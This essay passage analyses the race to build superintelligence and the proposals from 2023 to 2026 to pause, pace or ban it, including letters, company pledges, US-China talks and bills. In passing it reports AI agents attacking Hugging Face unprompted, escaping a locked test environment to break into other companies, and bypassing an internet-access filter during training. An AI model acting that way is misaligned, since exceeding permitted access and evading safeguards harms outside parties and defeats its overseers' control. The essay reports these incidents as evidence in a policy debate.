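Even without an agreement, governments might deter a secret developer by threatening to wreck its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will try to sabotage its project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres.

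Sabotage can stop a cheat's project before it succeeds, which lowers the gain from cheating, and it destroys expensive equipment, which raises the loss. It also gives a country that is far behind a way to respond. In Gan's model, the honest country can only restart its own programme, which is little use if it cannot catch up.

The threat works only against projects that rivals can find. A government that feared sabotage would have more reason to spread its chips over many sites, bury them or put them near cities, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. Rendall and colleagues point out that cyberattacks may not be enough, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they think a government might take that risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war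 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Suppose a government rates the harm from a rival's ASI at 100 and the harm from a nuclear war at 1,000. If a strike is certain to stop the project, it makes sense only when the chance of starting a war is below 10%. If the strike has only an even chance of working, the limit falls to 5%. A government that thinks ASI would kill everyone might rate both outcomes as equally bad, and would then accept a far greater risk of war. A cheat who knows this has more reason to believe the threat of a strike.

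Fear of ASI, by contrast, weakens a threat to resume the race. In his main example, Gan gives a race a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a country that catches its rival cheating is better off restarting its own programme. When he uses the 80% chance from his simulation of the same scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the follower has no reason to fear its response. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring costs too much, so an agreement could hold for little more than four months.

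*If Anyone Builds It* relies on force instead. It calls for the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom to make clear that they would treat any attempt to build ASI as a threat to their lives. It argues that even a leader who did not believe in the danger would hesitate to defy such a coalition. The threat is credible against a small state acting alone, but much less so against one of the coalition's own nuclear powers, which are also among the states best able to hide a large project.

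## 2023 to 2026: calls for a ban and how companies and governments answered

Real governments and developers have faced a milder form of the choice in these models since 2023, when campaigners first asked the leading AI companies to stop training more powerful systems. Their decisions give some evidence of how strong the last-to-disarm incentive is in practice.

### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

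In March 2023 *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The pause had to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people signed.

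No company stopped, although those terms would not have required any company to stop alone. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) notes that xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta kept releasing better models and that governments passed no enforceable rules. Because the companies never agreed to stop, this is weak evidence that they would break an agreement.

Companies also had a reason to carry on besides fear of rivals. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A company that sees no benefit in a joint pause is in what game theorists call deadlock, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which every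 company would be better off if all of them paused.

Others thought the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. He did not sign because he thought the real danger would come from AI smarter than humans. MIRI now wants countries to agree on a global moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI) and enforce it together. It considers human extinction the most likely result if anyone builds ASI soon with methods like today's.

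The Future of Life Institute moved closer to that position in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it:

1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
2. There is "strong public buy-in".

More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among them the AI pioneer Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. But a private citizen risks very little by signing. The statement also leaves out the details that a government would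 have to accept, including any limit on training, who would enforce the ban, and who would judge whether scientists agree.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, criticized the first condition. As the Marketing AI Institute reports, he asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. He concluded that a ban would need an official institution to build it, run by governments that already have armies and police. He said this sounded like "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". According to Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball also said that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

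Ball's question is hard to answer if the evidence can come only from a finished superintelligence, but easier if researchers can learn enough from weaker systems. Amodei calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine" for such work. But results from weaker systems may not hold for much stronger ones, so scientists might never agree and the ban might never end. Supporters who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would accept a permanent ban, though those who signed in the hope of a safe superintelligence later might not.

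### Companies that want to slow down together

In 2026 people inside the leading companies began to ask for a way to slow down, though mostly not for a ban. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might become able to build its own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wanted leading developers and governments to have a coordinated way to slow or temporarily pause their most advanced work.

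Anthropic, a leading AI developer, also made the last-to-disarm argument to explain why it would not stop on its own. In a passage quoted by Dawn, it wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately but that this "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. It said a useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories to agree, with rules on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it.

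On 28 July employees of several leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder stresses that they wanted the ability to slow this research and did not call for a stop or a pause. Zvi also notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, though he would go further.

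Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the signatories' statement fits the assurance game better. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, which implies that they would slow down if the others did. However, such a statement is easy to make, and employees do not decide what their companies do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the statement more weight by telling reporters that his company had helped with its wording and that he had discussed the need for a slower pace with the White House.

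The AI Futures Project proposed a much longer delay the same month. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the project's writers, who wants the development of superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. His plan has three steps:

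1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

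Anthropic committed to the first step, admitting evaluators, without waiting for other companies. This was fairly safe, since the company could keep working at full speed. Admitting evaluators can still help bring about the next step, because if they can tell each company what its rivals are doing, each has more reason to expect the others to slow down too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan.

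Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed the criticism of commercial racing but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and was about to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position would suit the leader best, because companies further behind would lose a chance to catch up. Altman's support weakens this objection only a little, since OpenAI is also near the front.

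The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that a speed limit on self-improving AI would be hard to verify. Amodei's model for such a limit is the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the superpowers capped their missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside a company could tell the difference, but China is unlikely to give American evaluators such access soon.

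In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. Amodei rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI would bring great benefits, and he thinks developers can make it safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

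### Miotti's alternative to pacing

Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a slower route to superintelligence would do "nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". He wants strong countries to ban superintelligence at home, sign agreements with one another, and deter everyone else from building it, partly through the West's control of advanced chips. Under his proposal, AI for defence, science and ordinary business would stay legal, and there would be no global regulator.

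Bostrom's argument about the order of inventions implies that a slowdown is enough if it gives researchers time to find a reliable way to control superintelligence before anyone builds it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Miotti doubts that developers will solve the problem on any schedule that companies would accept.

In an earlier article, *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), Miotti cited the recovery of the ozone layer as proof that countries can work together to stop a threat to humanity. Bostrom, Sotala and Yampolskiy had already given reasons why ozone-depleting chemicals were easier to ban than AI.

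| Call | Request | Who would have to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Pause in training for at least six months | All key developers, or governments |
| Future of Life Institute statement, October 2025 | Ban on superintelligence until both conditions are true | Not specified |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for slowing down later | The American government and international partners |
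| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower progress without a halt | Companies first, then democracies, then authoritarian states |
| Miotti, September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence | A coalition strong enough to deter other countries |

### How companies treated going first

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

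This rule is sensible for one company but troubling if every company adopts it. A laboratory six months ahead can pause for three months and still be first. If one laboratory is far ahead of another, it may pause, but the other keeps going until the lead is gone. If the two are level, neither has a significant lead, so the rule requires neither to pause. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, haste is most dangerous when competition is this close.

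OpenAI's founding charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). This would remove much of the reason to race, since the company in second place would join the leader's project. But OpenAI would itself decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, so it could easily find a reason to keep competing.

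Both companies nevertheless stopped some work on their own in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, as Axios reported. The pauses were narrower than that word suggests:

- **OpenAI, summer:** It stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, for two weeks where the training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026).
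- **Anthropic, summer:** It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It described these steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- **OpenAI, September:** After an agent got around a filter on internet access during training, OpenAI stopped the affected run. It also said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident of its additional safeguards.

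These pauses disprove the simplest version of the argument, that no competitor ever stops alone, but they are weak evidence that a company would accept falling behind its competitors. Two weeks is about a thirteenth of the six-month lead over China that Scher and colleagues estimated for American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back in the same summer, so neither gave the other much chance to get ahead.

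A company whose agents break into other businesses also has selfish reasons to stop, including lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. In terms of the earlier tables, the incident lowered the payoff for continuing, whatever rivals did. A company gives up much less by repairing a fault that threatens the company itself than by abandoning a working technology that threatens everyone. Outsiders also had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts of what they had stopped.

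### Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes his answer to a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland: "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. Vice President Vance called the companies' request for regulation a Trojan horse, but Miotti also quotes him telling them, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Later in September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

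Trump's words matter because governments act on what they believe. A Chinese official who hears that the American president expects one winner has less reason to trust an American promise to hold back. Trump's words are not evidence, however, that the winner would take everything.

Trump did accept voluntary measures. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), describes the accord's main elements as internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord has no legal force. Its measures could help outsiders check how carefully a company works, but a company can follow them all and still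 race its competitors to build more powerful AI.

Amodei's plan met with suspicion in China. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, calling it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, had already noted that Anthropic called for a coordinated pause within days of reportedly filing to sell shares. Neither is an official statement of the Chinese government's position. The newspaper's complaint has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and make sure that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. *Pravda* objected to the Baruch Plan in 1946 on similar grounds.

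The New Indian Express analyses this part of the plan with a model from KU Leuven in Belgium and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four situations, called Subversion, the leading country pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, this ends when the follower comes to fear a catastrophe more, and reducing the supply of chips does not stop it. Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

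Fear of a catastrophe can matter more than chip controls, as a simple example shows. Suppose the follower values winning at 10 and a joint pause at 3, and sees a 10% chance that its AI will cause a catastrophe worth −20. Building AI is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, which is 4 more than the pause. If a secret project lowers the follower's payoff by 0.5, has a 50% chance of success and otherwise leaves the pause intact, the expected gain from cheating is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5. Chip controls that halve the chance of success reduce this gain to 0.5, so the follower still gains by cheating. If it comes to value the catastrophe at −60, building is worth only 3, the same as the pause, and it loses by cheating however many chips it has. With the catastrophe at −20, chip controls would prevent cheating only if they pushed the chance of success below 12.5%.

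The United States and China have made a modest start on direct talks about AI. After Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The reporting channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It requires neither side to give anything up, which probably made it easier to agree on, and it does not restrict how fast either side develops AI.

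### Bills to ban superintelligence

Some British politicians want their country to ban superintelligence before others do. Lord Hunt, in Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, accepts that military powers have a clear incentive to seek an advantage from it, but argues that they would also risk losing control of their own weapons. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argues more fully in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should first prohibit developing superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere.

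On 8 September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to do this, with support from several parties. Miotti, whose group promoted the bill, calls it the first of its kind in the world. Later that month more than 70 parliamentarians asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. Such a bill has little chance of becoming law unless the government backs it.

American companies lead the race, so Britain would give up less than the United States by going first, but a British ban would have little direct effect on those companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American owner could move the banned work abroad. Similarly, most countries in the 2017 nuclear ban treaty had never had nuclear weapons. Browne hopes that Britain could still persuade others, as it did when it held the first international summit on AI safety in 2023.

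In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill to ban superintelligence and work towards an international ban. The demand gained more support in November, after Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it. Wang urged his industry to stop assuming that superintelligence was inevitable, but he did not ask for a ban. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari then called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

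### The case against a ban and the replies to it

Critics of a ban dispute the danger itself. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a computer industry veteran's reply to Miotti, argues that intelligence is a collection of different skills, so it makes little sense to say that a machine has passed the human level. It adds that programs have helped to write other programs for decades, and that almost every process of improvement eventually levels off. It also argues that the idea that machines will form their own goals and exterminate people comes from science fiction.

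Supporters of a ban can accept some of this. A machine could be better than people at hacking, persuasion and weapons design even if intelligence is not a single measurable quantity. Improvement may level off, but possibly only after AI has become dangerous. Browne adds that leading scientists see no technical way to control AI more intelligent than humans. The Hugging Face attack also counts against the claim that unwanted goals are science fiction, because the agents attacked targets that nobody had given them. The attack shows that AI systems can pursue a task in harmful ways, but not that they would want to exterminate anyone, and it did little economic damage.

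Delaying advanced AI would also delay its benefits. Persuasion points out that an AI able to design a deadly virus could also help design a vaccine against it, and that advanced AI might protect people from asteroids, climate change or famine. Amodei makes the same point from personal experience, as his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Miotti replies that his ban would leave other AI legal, including AI for science. This answers the objection only if narrower systems can deliver most of the benefits. If they can't, and superintelligence would prevent a third of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year ban would result in 200 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the ban would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Hinton puts the chance that AI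 wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, so by his estimate the ban would have to remove at most a quarter of the risk. By the same count of lives, someone who thinks the whole risk is below 2.5% should oppose the ban.

Mindplex uses the last-to-disarm argument to oppose the 2025 statement. It argues that if the West stopped, China would speed up and might gain a monopoly on superintelligence, while North Korea, Iran and criminal groups would work in secret. It sees a good superintelligence as the only real protection against a bad one.

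The warning about criminals is the weakest part, at least while training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and a large power supply. China, however, has both. Miotti answers that no country should rely on its own ban and that the coalition must deter anyone who tries to build superintelligence. That is a serious reply for most countries, but he does not explain how the coalition would deter a nuclear power that refused to join. The proposal for a good superintelligence also has a gap, because it assumes that developers already know how to control one. If they did, the statement's first condition for lifting the ban would nearly be met.

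Browne answers, as *If Anyone Builds It* does, that no government has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. But in September Trump was still describing AI as a race that one side would win.
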